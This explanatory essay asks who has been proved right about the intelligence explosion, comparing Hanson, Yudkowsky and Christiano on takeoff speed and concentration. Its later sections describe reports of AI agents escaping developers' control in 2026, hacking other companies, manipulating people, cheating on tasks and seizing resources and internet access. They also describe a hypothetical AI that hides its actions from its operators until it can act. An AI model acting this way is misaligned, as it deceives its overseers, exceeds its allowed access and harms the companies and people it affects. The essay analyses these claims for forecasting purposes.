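# Who has been proved right about the intelligence explosion? The rival claims and why they are hard to score

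## What was predicted, by whom and in what words

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI improves AI, with each gain bringing the next one sooner. The usual proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Since 2008 researchers have disagreed about whether such a rise would take days or decades, whether a single project or the whole world economy would go through it, and whether it would happen at all. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", though they differ on where it starts and ends.

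Broadly, one camp expects a sudden takeoff inside a single project, and another expects a gradual one across many firms and several years. Sceptics expect no self-sustaining explosion. People in each camp now say that events since 2020 support their view, and checking those claims has to start with what they wrote at the time.

### Good's argument of 1965

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably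 be an 'intelligence explosion'". He expected human intelligence to fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people needed to make.

In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his date but leaves his mechanism untested, because he made a conditional prediction about what would follow once the machine existed. He guessed that the first machine would "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them. His argument does not specify how long the explosion would take or whether it would involve one machine or many, and later writers have argued mostly about these two questions.

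### The debate of 2008 to 2013

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, as Dai and Crowley note in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then collected the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later texts in a book of the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

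Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build tools for building better tools and had a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, however good the founding idea, and he asked why a small AI team should fare any differently.

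Yudkowsky argued that an AI that rewrites its own design would change the process that improves it. Evolution made brains, and brains made science and machinery, but these products hardly ever redesigned the process that had made them. He illustrated the difference with interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest gains a fixed amount each year, so wealth follows y = mt. Someone who reinvests it gains in proportion to their existing wealth, so dy/dt = my, and wealth grows exponentially, as e^(mt).

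Human researchers, whose brains ran at a constant speed, were already improving computing hardware exponentially. If the researchers ran on the improving hardware, Yudkowsky suggested, a naive model would be dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite time C. He didn't mean the infinity literally, but he thought a process that fed back into itself in this way "should either flatline or blow up". It would follow a moderate path, through what he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole", only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

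He gave examples of self-improvement that stopped. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can be run on its own code, but it gets faster only once. Eurisko, an early AI program, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. Runaway improvement would need something like a chain reaction in uranium, where each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

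Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast and local rise in one AI's ability, over "weeks or hours". When he listed his positions in December 2008, he said that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". The short timescale applied only after the AI reached a critical point, and he allowed for some number of years in which human programmers pushed it there. He expected a short foom partly because of arithmetic. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Yudkowsky thought this was a narrow band on the full scale of possible durations, so a foom would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and in the slow case some quicker AI would overtake it. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the timescale story.

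He did not think anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff, and wrote that he would "stick to qualitative predictions". Some were fairly definite all the same, because he named outcomes that his analysis ruled out:

- A self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity up to the level of a very smart human and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI up to human level and somewhat past it, and it goes on improving smoothly without ever exploding.
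- Many specialised AIs, none of them more competent than a human overall, trade skills with one another and speed up together as an economy.

He allowed for smooth progress, driven by researchers, up to average human ability, but said it would count against him to some degree.

The trading economy was Yudkowsky's attempt to describe what Hanson expected, and Yudkowsky warned that he might have it wrong. Hanson's own statement is in some ways more dramatic. Because growth had jumped with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, he thought people should watch for another jump within the next century. The transition would take several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times as fast, doubling every week to month. He expected the cause to be "ems", emulations of whole human brains running on computers, and thought designed AI would probably come later.

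Hanson did not accept that one AI could do this by itself. "But the real sticking point seems to be locality," he wrote. He divided a mind into architecture, meaning its few most important and least separable features, and content, meaning the many small modular pieces that developers can share or sell. If AIs get better mainly by gathering content, he argued, the whole sector may grow very quickly, but it is hard to picture "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". To gain such a lead through architecture, a project would need many deep insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough".

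He also distrusted the equations. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet growth is usually just exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of those factors and leaves out diminishing returns can derive growth that accelerates to infinity.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even about the size of the jump in question. Hanson put it at over twenty orders of magnitude within about a week, measured by an AI's total capacity to do things, or roughly its economic output. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, and that he had in mind two to six orders of magnitude between the critical point and advanced nanotechnology, and more after that.

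The last major text in the book, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starts from Good's paragraph and examines what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in improving itself. It treats local and distributed explosions as separate cases, and its closing section presents the subject as an open problem.

### Christiano's restatement

Machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation in the following years, which made Hanson's version of the gradual view less relevant. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts this in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* and says that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over from Hanson in arguing for the gradual view.

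In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that by the time the most powerful AI systems arrive, weaker ones will already have made the economy grow at an extraordinary rate. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build than the invention itself, so someone will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much.

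Christiano also defined "slow takeoff" numerically. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and likewise that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore mean far faster growth than economists have ever measured for the world as a whole. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Whether the doubling test is a good one was also disputed.

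Christiano and Yudkowsky took up the argument directly in 2021, partly on a Discord chat server, where they met on 14 September according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. Christiano made the same reply about self-improvement as about technology in general. He said that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will exist before one that is great at it, and that research will already have sped up by the time the great one arrives. Yudkowsky answered that some inventions have no useful halfway version. His example was the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than enlarging the wings of an earlier one that had failed.

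### Speed, smoothness and concentration

By this time "takeoff" covered how fast AI would improve, how smoothly, and how many groups would control it. Christiano opened his 2018 essay by contrasting "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. Someone who expects one company to improve its AI smoothly but still outpace all the others doesn't clearly fit either description.

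Forecasters use "slow" and "fast" to mean different speeds. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with the scale of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasted months or years, and "fast" if it lasted minutes to days. A takeoff in which output takes four years to double is slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would also be moderate on Bostrom's scale, but it would not be slow in Christiano's sense without a four-year doubling of world output before it. Hanson, who took the gradualist side in 2008, foresaw an economy doubling every month or faster, which is much quicker than the one-year doubling Christiano used to mark the fast end.

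Progress is smooth, or continuous, if it makes no large leap above trend on a stated measure, and it can still be very fast. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to the point a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski down. He was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

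Whether growth looks smooth also depends on what is measured. Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's point with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ grows at the same rate throughout, but hardly anyone living through it would call the change smooth.

Hanson used "locality" to mean concentration, so a local takeoff is one in which a single project pulls far ahead of everyone else. In November 2008 he listed things that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. Early wins that make later wins easier widen it, while leaks of information and shared technical standards narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed with which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on recursivity and on the advantage that builds up from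 earlier wins. Hanson focused on other factors, as might be expected of an economist who had studied how firms copy one another.

### The expectation of no explosion

The third camp expects no self-sustaining explosion, fast or slow, local or shared. Its members can grant that AI helps with AI research, as compilers and search engines did before it, but they deny that the help compounds. In the uranium pile analogy, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If k is 0.5, the first gain leads to half a gain, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of twice the first. If k is 0.9, the total is ten times the first, which could change the world a lot, but the process still dies out. It sustains itself only if k is 1 or more.

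Yudkowsky had already answered a version of this in June 2008. People often asked him, he wrote, what would happen if an AI needed exponentially more self-rewriting for each further step of improvement. He answered that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and had not seemed to need exponentially more time for each step. Hanson's remarks on diminishing returns fit the sceptics' view better, although he was not sceptical about a great acceleration. Neither was Christiano, who expected output to double in four years and later in one. Someone who thinks k stays below 1 has no reason to expect AI research by AI to cause either doubling.

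Since 2020 people in all three camps have pointed to the same events. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, converse and produce software, have improved quickly. Companies have spent heavily on the computing power to train and run them, and AI now does part of the work of AI research.

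## The case that events bear out a sudden takeoff

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he "came off better than Robin Hanson in our FOOM debate", judging by how history had gone. He added that his early view of how much AI would matter had held up better than what most effective altruists outside his own circle were saying at the time. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.)

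No AI has overtaken the rest of the world within weeks, so Yudkowsky's case has to be indirect. He challenges Hanson's argument about content, which applies to ordinary AI as well as to superhuman AI. If ordinary AI needs less accumulated knowledge and fewer specialised parts than Hanson thought, one of the main obstacles to a local takeoff is smaller than he thought. Yudkowsky says AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 showed that ordinary AI needs less of both.

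### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions, and began by learning from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and learned without human games. It played against itself, searching ahead at each turn for a better move than the network would have picked alone, and training then adjusted the network to favour that move. After three days it played at a superhuman level, and it became the strongest AlphaGo yet.

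Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, called this "an element of evidence" for his side. Go players had worked out opening sequences and tactics over centuries and taught them to children, and DeepMind got a stronger program by leaving all of it out. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be saying that this sort of accumulated knowledge would stop any AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. Yudkowsky had argued in their debate that humans owe their lead over chimpanzees largely to a better architecture. Hanson had answered that this was a one-time gain that let people start accumulating culture, but at least in Go, a better architecture had now beaten the accumulated culture.

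DeepMind had also managed without a market of component suppliers. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build the same program, it was because Google had special chips, DeepMind's staff knew how to use existing ideas, or both. In two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. No AI had redesigned itself along the way, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

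He expected the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, and replied that people still took centuries to learn the game. He said that if Hanson's side now wanted to argue that the real world contains facts no AI can learn quickly, however fast it thinks, they should write that assumption down and watch for signs that it was wrong. He also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and would have "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

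Hanson replied within days. He agreed that AI often makes rapid progress in narrow fields, but said the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the world economy's. He argued that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and said he had never claimed that all of them had been found. To do most real work, he argued, people combine many simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the resulting complexity. When a reader pressed him on how much the result should count, he compared it to the difference between having N simple general tools and N+1.

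Hanson's reply holds up well on AlphaGo Zero itself, since the program could only play Go and his 2008 position allowed for narrow successes. But he also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which looks far too long given the language models of the following years.

Those same models complicate Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge. The pseudonymous reviewer 1a3orn, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), accepted that AlphaGo Zero was some evidence for Yudkowsky, but weighed it against later systems. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game that hides information from the players and resembles the real world much more than Go does, first learned from human games. Developers trained GPT-4 on a sizeable share of everything people have written. 1a3orn thought the score on this point depended on whether language models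 or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more for general intelligence, and left that question open. So far language models have mattered more. Developers now also train them by rewarding success on tasks, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but the models still start from human text.

### GPT-3 and the claim about generality

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The company had trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and it turned out that the model could also translate, answer questions, do simple sums and write bits of code, without separate training for each. GPT-3 has a simple design. It is more or less one very large transformer, the standard type of neural network for language.

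In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. He said Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected developers to have to train AI on many separate subjects, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky recalled answering in his debate with Hanson that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. He said he had argued that complex architectures should generalise across subjects, and that GPT-3 generalised more than he had argued, with a simpler architecture. He concluded that events had landed well beyond his own position on what he called the "Eliezer-Robin axis", even further from Hanson's view than he had been.

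Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's. But he thought it also counted against Yudkowsky's separate view that the ability to reason is closely tied to pursuing goals in the world, because GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

1a3orn searched the 2013 book of the debate for the cortex argument, using the terms "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and did not find it. The review lists the whole claim, that simple architectures will generalise well, under "Claim probably not made", but includes some related claims. Yudkowsky had written that an AI could hardly do biology research at something like a human level without a whole mind that could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with a single humanlike skill to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. This is a claim about how broad such an AI's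 abilities would be, and it leaves open how simple its design would be. He had also said that perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated AI from human level. That need not imply a simple design because, as 1a3orn points out, steering a rocket also rests on a few basic insights and rockets are complicated machines.

The failed search does not show that Yudkowsky made the exchange up. He and Hanson may have had it outside the book. A search for three words would also miss the same argument made in other words, and 1a3orn skimmed parts of the book and asked readers to send in anything overlooked. The search does not help Hanson either, because if his view made a system like GPT-3 unlikely, then GPT-3 counts against that view regardless of what Yudkowsky said in reply.

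It does matter for who gets credit. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that being unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect wasn't enough, and that "it kinda is important to say it in advance". He thought Dario Amodei, who worked on the model at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had met that standard by predicting that just making networks bigger would keep improving them. Unless the missing passage turns up, Yudkowsky has not met it for GPT-3, because his recorded claim about breadth was about AI that works at roughly a human level, which GPT-3 did not.

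A better argument for Yudkowsky's side doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In his 2017 reply, Hanson wrote that the best evidence would be the complexity of broad, capable systems, and that until such systems existed people could look at the strongest and broadest ones available. A reader who found Hanson more convincing than Yudkowsky commented that long-run data showing AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would push him "somewhat strongly" the other way. OpenAI then built GPT-3 with almost the same design as GPT-2 and over a hundred times the size. Anyone who had adopted the reader's test in 2017 should have moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view in 2020.

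How far they should have moved depends on what counts as complexity. The program that defines GPT-3 is short, but the trained network contains 175 billion numbers learned from human writing. Hanson could call that a simple program with an enormous amount of content, and he had written during the debate that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

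A likelihood ratio measures the size of the update by comparing how probable an observation was on each view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2008 something like GPT-3 had a 5% chance of existing by 2020 on Yudkowsky's view and a 1% chance on Hanson's. GPT-3 would then favour Yudkowsky's view by five to one, even though it would have surprised both men. Neither of them wrote down such numbers, and it is easy now to choose numbers that give the answer one wants.

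The single "axis" is also a problem because it treats generality and timing as one question. In another discussion from 2021, Yudkowsky said he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to get systems that generalise, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling AI up to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement. That made it more plausible to him that the world would spend a while with powerful but not superintelligent AI before a foom began, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone. So the evidence that put reality beyond his position on generality also moved him towards the gradualists on timing. A reader who hears only that reality was more extreme than Yudkowsky would probably assume it had moved him away from them.

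### The importance of AI

Yudkowsky also claims that he saw how important AI would be when few people did. Some critics grant him a large early role. Transformer's *Book Review*, an unfavourable review of his recent book, recounts that he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first major backer. Yudkowsky wrote the book with his colleague Nate Soares. In a 2025 blog post about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that "having failed to see as far ahead as they did" he ought at least to update his views.

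Against people who dismissed advanced AI as science fiction, this is probably the strongest of Yudkowsky's claims. Against Hanson it has almost no force, since both men went into the debate thinking that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century. Yudkowsky also had a hand in bringing about what he foresaw. Transformer argues that Thiel's money helped to start the AI race that Yudkowsky had warned against, and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

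Being right about AI's importance is also little evidence of being right about takeoff speed, because leading gradualists expect AI to matter just as much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised an interview from November 2026 in which Christiano put the chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. Yudkowsky's supporters could fairly take some encouragement from that, because a superintelligence on that schedule would leave very little time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano, in 2018, expected to come first. But this is a forecast of something Christiano thinks probably won't happen, so it can't yet confirm anybody's theory.

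### The claims of 2025 and 2026

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI president Soares published on 16 September 2025, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The title is a conditional prediction, so a year in which nobody built such an AI cannot test it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, written for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) "consider how the book aged", beginning with a review of the year. They report that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could now do hours of a programmer's work. In their account, agents started to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. By July agents had hacked other companies, and agents in a similar incident at Anthropic had manipulated people. They also say that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on their tasks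 and acquire resources and internet access, and that several such groups arose, were wiped out and started again over the summer.

These events are good evidence for MIRI's long-standing argument that capable AI systems will do things their developers never wanted. They are much weaker evidence of a sudden and local takeoff. The trouble built up over months, it affected two competing companies in the same summer, and the groups of agents did not survive. None of that looks like one project leaving everyone else behind. Yudkowsky can answer, though, that he never expected a foom until AI had passed a critical point.

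One item in the review comes closer. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model, and that in April it announced Project Glasswing to head off a cybersecurity crisis. If Anthropic was caught off guard, this is the kind of jump in a dangerous skill that Yudkowsky's side expects more of. But a skill can surprise a model's developers even if it fits the trend set by earlier models.

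## The case that events bear out gradual progress

Gradualists make two claims that are easy to confuse. Hanson claims that many firms will advance together, with methods spreading quickly and no single project leaping ahead of the rest. Christiano claims that progress will be smooth, with AI earning large revenue, drawing large investment and getting steadily better at jobs such as coding before it can transform the world. Neither claim implies the other. For example, if twenty companies all made the same sudden leap in the same month, that would fit Hanson's claim but contradict Christiano's.

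### Hanson and the missing runaway project

No company since 2020 has done what Hanson's imaginary UberTool set out to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell models close to the best available, and they pick up one another's methods quickly. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. OpenAI released the first reasoning models around the end of 2024, according to the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These models work through a problem at length before answering. By the following summer, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had systems that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

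Hanson gave a general reason for expecting this in a later podcast debate about AI risk. He argued that small parts of the world rarely grow much faster than the whole for long, because they grow mainly by trading with everyone else, and that past growth depended more on spreading innovations than on inventing them. On that view, a project loses most of what makes growth possible if it hides its inventions and ignores other people's. His opponent replied that slow diffusion would not hold back one very large AI, which could spread an innovation through itself in under a millisecond.

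Evidence from today's AI industry can't settle that exchange. Ideas still spread between companies largely because people change jobs, read rivals' papers and study rivals' products. If an AI did its own research inside one company, far fewer ideas might leak out. Hanson's predictions about concentration have therefore held up in a period when people have directed most of the research, but both men think the decisive period is still to come. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suggested postponing judgment on most of the 2008 questions for roughly this reason.

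Yudkowsky also denies that a crowded industry rules out a lone winner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, he argues that a field can attract a trillion dollars while the design that matters sits "off to one side". He compared the Wright brothers' aeroplane with all the money then going into travelling machines, and the first atomic pile with all military research. Many firms were investing in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, he wrote, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's computing power was trying to build that system.

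Earlier in the same conversation, Christiano had attributed AlphaGo's jump to the move from lone programmers to a large laboratory. He said individual projects get giant wins all the time, but the best projects in a well-funded field have already taken the easy ones. This seems right about language models so far, since the best-funded projects have built the most capable systems. That counts somewhat against the expectation that a breakthrough will come from an overlooked prototype, though a single exception would be enough to support Yudkowsky's view.

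The chip market gives Hanson's side less support. Christiano said in 2021 that Nvidia, which makes the processors most AI developers use, was selling them at about ten times cost. He expected competition to reduce that margin and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and the chip companies he had bought instead rose 50%. Nvidia went on to do extremely well. Yudkowsky had remarked that such a margin sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish", but he made no counter-prediction, so he gets little credit. Still, Nvidia kept a large lead even though its rivals had a strong incentive to catch up.

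Hanson's worst miss was about what would cause the acceleration. In 2008 he expected brain emulations to come before designed AI, but nobody has emulated a human brain. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a more recent passage in which he expects a transition "sometime in the next few centuries", rather than within one century as before. He thinks it would last roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months or faster. He names AI as the most likely cause, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms".

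Hanson has kept his way of measuring progress. In the podcast debate he said he cares most about the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people. Extrapolating from that share, he thought human-level AI could take a hundred years, and he did not find it crazy that people might still be better at some jobs in 2100. The share has not yet changed dramatically, which probably explains why language models have changed Hanson's views less than those of most people in this debate. But it would also be slow to reflect an extremely capable AI that had not yet reached the job market. His opponent preferred to track how many kinds of problem AI can handle and how well, and by that measure the last few years look very different.

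Hanson can fairly claim that no project has pulled far ahead of the others, but not that events followed the path he described. His long timescale now weakens his side's case.

### What Christiano expected in 2021

Christiano's claim is easier to check because he attached some numbers to it. He told Yudkowsky that in any field AI would gradually become more useful until its output was comparable to people's. He thought its impact would then take something like a year to double, rather than weeks. In programming, he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding very significantly before the end.

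Their example was Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, and expected "various jumps" from there. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He guessed that its annual revenue would quickly reach some figure below $10 million and then double every year.

Coding has gone roughly as he described. Assistants that completed a few lines gave way to agents that do hours of a programmer's work, as Yudkowsky and his colleagues themselves reported in 2026. The change took about five years. 80,000 Hours describes AI in general as having "gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". Opinion has changed more abruptly than the technology. After a period of doubt about short timelines in 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict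 an imminent intelligence explosion.

His revenue figure was almost certainly too low. Five doublings from $10 million come to $320 million, and coding assistants probably earn many times that now. An underestimate doesn't support sceptics, but it doesn't clearly support smooth progress either, since revenue that multiplied by ten in a year would look more like one of Yudkowsky's jumps. The two discussed a bet on whether Codex's income would grow as a smooth exponential or be "jumpier", but never agreed how to measure the difference. Yudkowsky also pointed out that competition can limit sellers' revenue even when their product becomes far more valuable to users.

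Christiano's boldest forecast was about investment. He put the world's annual spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion, with perhaps another $100 billion on hardware research. By the time things got "crazy", he expected spending to be more like trillions, largely in hope of future profit, and thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to stop AI from earning that much.

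That remark makes investment one of the better tests between them, and so far the evidence favours Christiano. According to *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, a second-hand summary of various forecasts, spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is heading for $650 to $700 billion. Most of that is for data centres and chips, so it isn't directly comparable with his $10 billion for research, but a few such years would add up to trillions. Revenue has not reached the trillions. Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, so heavy spending supports him only if it builds up gradually enough for competitors to keep pace.

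Christiano thought it "very likely" that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like Christiano's story starting to come true. World output has not grown that fast, and 10% growth in one year is a much weaker requirement than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

### The 2025 rereading

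In August and September 2025, people on the forum LessWrong discussed how past claims about takeoff had aged, in a thread started by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. One participant had just reread part of the 2021 exchange and thought Christiano looked "mildly better" than Yudkowsky. The participant said Christiano had predicted a smoother rise in coding ability, as well as more impact, revenue and investment before AI reached human level, which the world seemed to be on track for.

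The same participant conceded that Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, though that felt like an aside, and that Yudkowsky had come out ahead in their bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. The participant found the rest hard to judge because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions.

Steady progress seems to be only mild evidence for Christiano over Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also told Christiano that ten more years of AI as "a pretty big deal" without AGI would surprise him only mildly. Because he spread his expectations so widely, he gave steady outcomes less weight than Christiano did, and each one counts slightly against him. The investment boom counts more against him, since he had come close to ruling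 it out.

Mathematics supports the case for gradual progress less well than coding does. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. Another participant in the 2025 thread objected that the best models could barely reason until December 2024, and that two of them reached Olympiad gold eight months later. "Barely" is debatable, but few people watching at the time would have called that progress slow.

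### Smooth trends and sudden effects

None of this answers Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano, which is that steady technical progress need not have steady effects on the world. In his example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has every reason to behave well and wait, but one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The difference in skill is small and the two systems might be hours apart, so a graph of the skill would show a smooth line even though the behavior would change suddenly.

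Yudkowsky answered Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvers similarly, by returning to the uranium pile, where a tiny change decides whether a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. If k, the average number of further reactions each reaction triggers, is 0.999, a single reaction leads to about a thousand in all before the process dies out. If k is 1.001, the process keeps growing.

The arithmetic also supports Christiano's view. When k is 1.001, each round is only a tenth of a percent larger than the one before, so the reaction needs almost 700 rounds to double. Neutrons get through 700 rounds very quickly, but if a round of AI research took a month, 700 would take 58 years. Crossing the threshold determines whether there is an explosion, while its speed depends on how long each round takes and how far k rises above 1. An AI that shortened the rounds and raised k as it improved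 could still explode quickly, but crossing the threshold doesn't by itself imply the timescale of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky proposed.

Christiano's own reply was that if some system could foom in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". This is persuasive if developers are already using every system they have to improve the next one, but weaker if they hold back. Christiano accepted this, and thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused for some time to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

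Part of Patel's November 2026 interview with Christiano is about why revenue growth is slowing when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that "AI progress doubled". If ability and revenue keep diverging, revenue will give less warning of what AI can do than Christiano expected in 2021, and events will look somewhat more like what Yudkowsky described, with powerful systems arriving before they have had time to earn much.

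### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

In that interview Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, gave his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He was describing much the same process as in 2021 with an earlier date, although the forecast can sound like a gradualist changing sides. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that apart from the timing, Christiano's account was remarkably close to what he might have said in 2016.

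Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI development is becoming more automated, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour going into AI research. In 2021 he suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, doubling it again might take six months, and the next doubling three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the whole remaining series (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...) would take 12 months. Bottlenecks would break the pattern at some point, but his gradual model already implied roughly a year for the final stretch, and progress could be continuous throughout.

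Christiano's economic predictions are in more doubt. Superintelligence by November 2027 would rule out the four-year doubling, and perhaps even a year of 10% growth beforehand. He acknowledged a version of this in 2021, when he said his prediction would have been wrong if AI completely transformed the world in 2025. But by Alexander's account, he had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so he doesn't contradict himself by giving the same chance to an outcome that would fail his test. He would have a problem if that outcome occurred, or if he also expected most of the later scenarios to fail the test.

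He also does not think a continuous process would feel gradual to the people living through it. He told Patel there was "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He put the risk of AI taking over within the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed. He doubted that companies' risk assessments were mature enough to detect problems, and he wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

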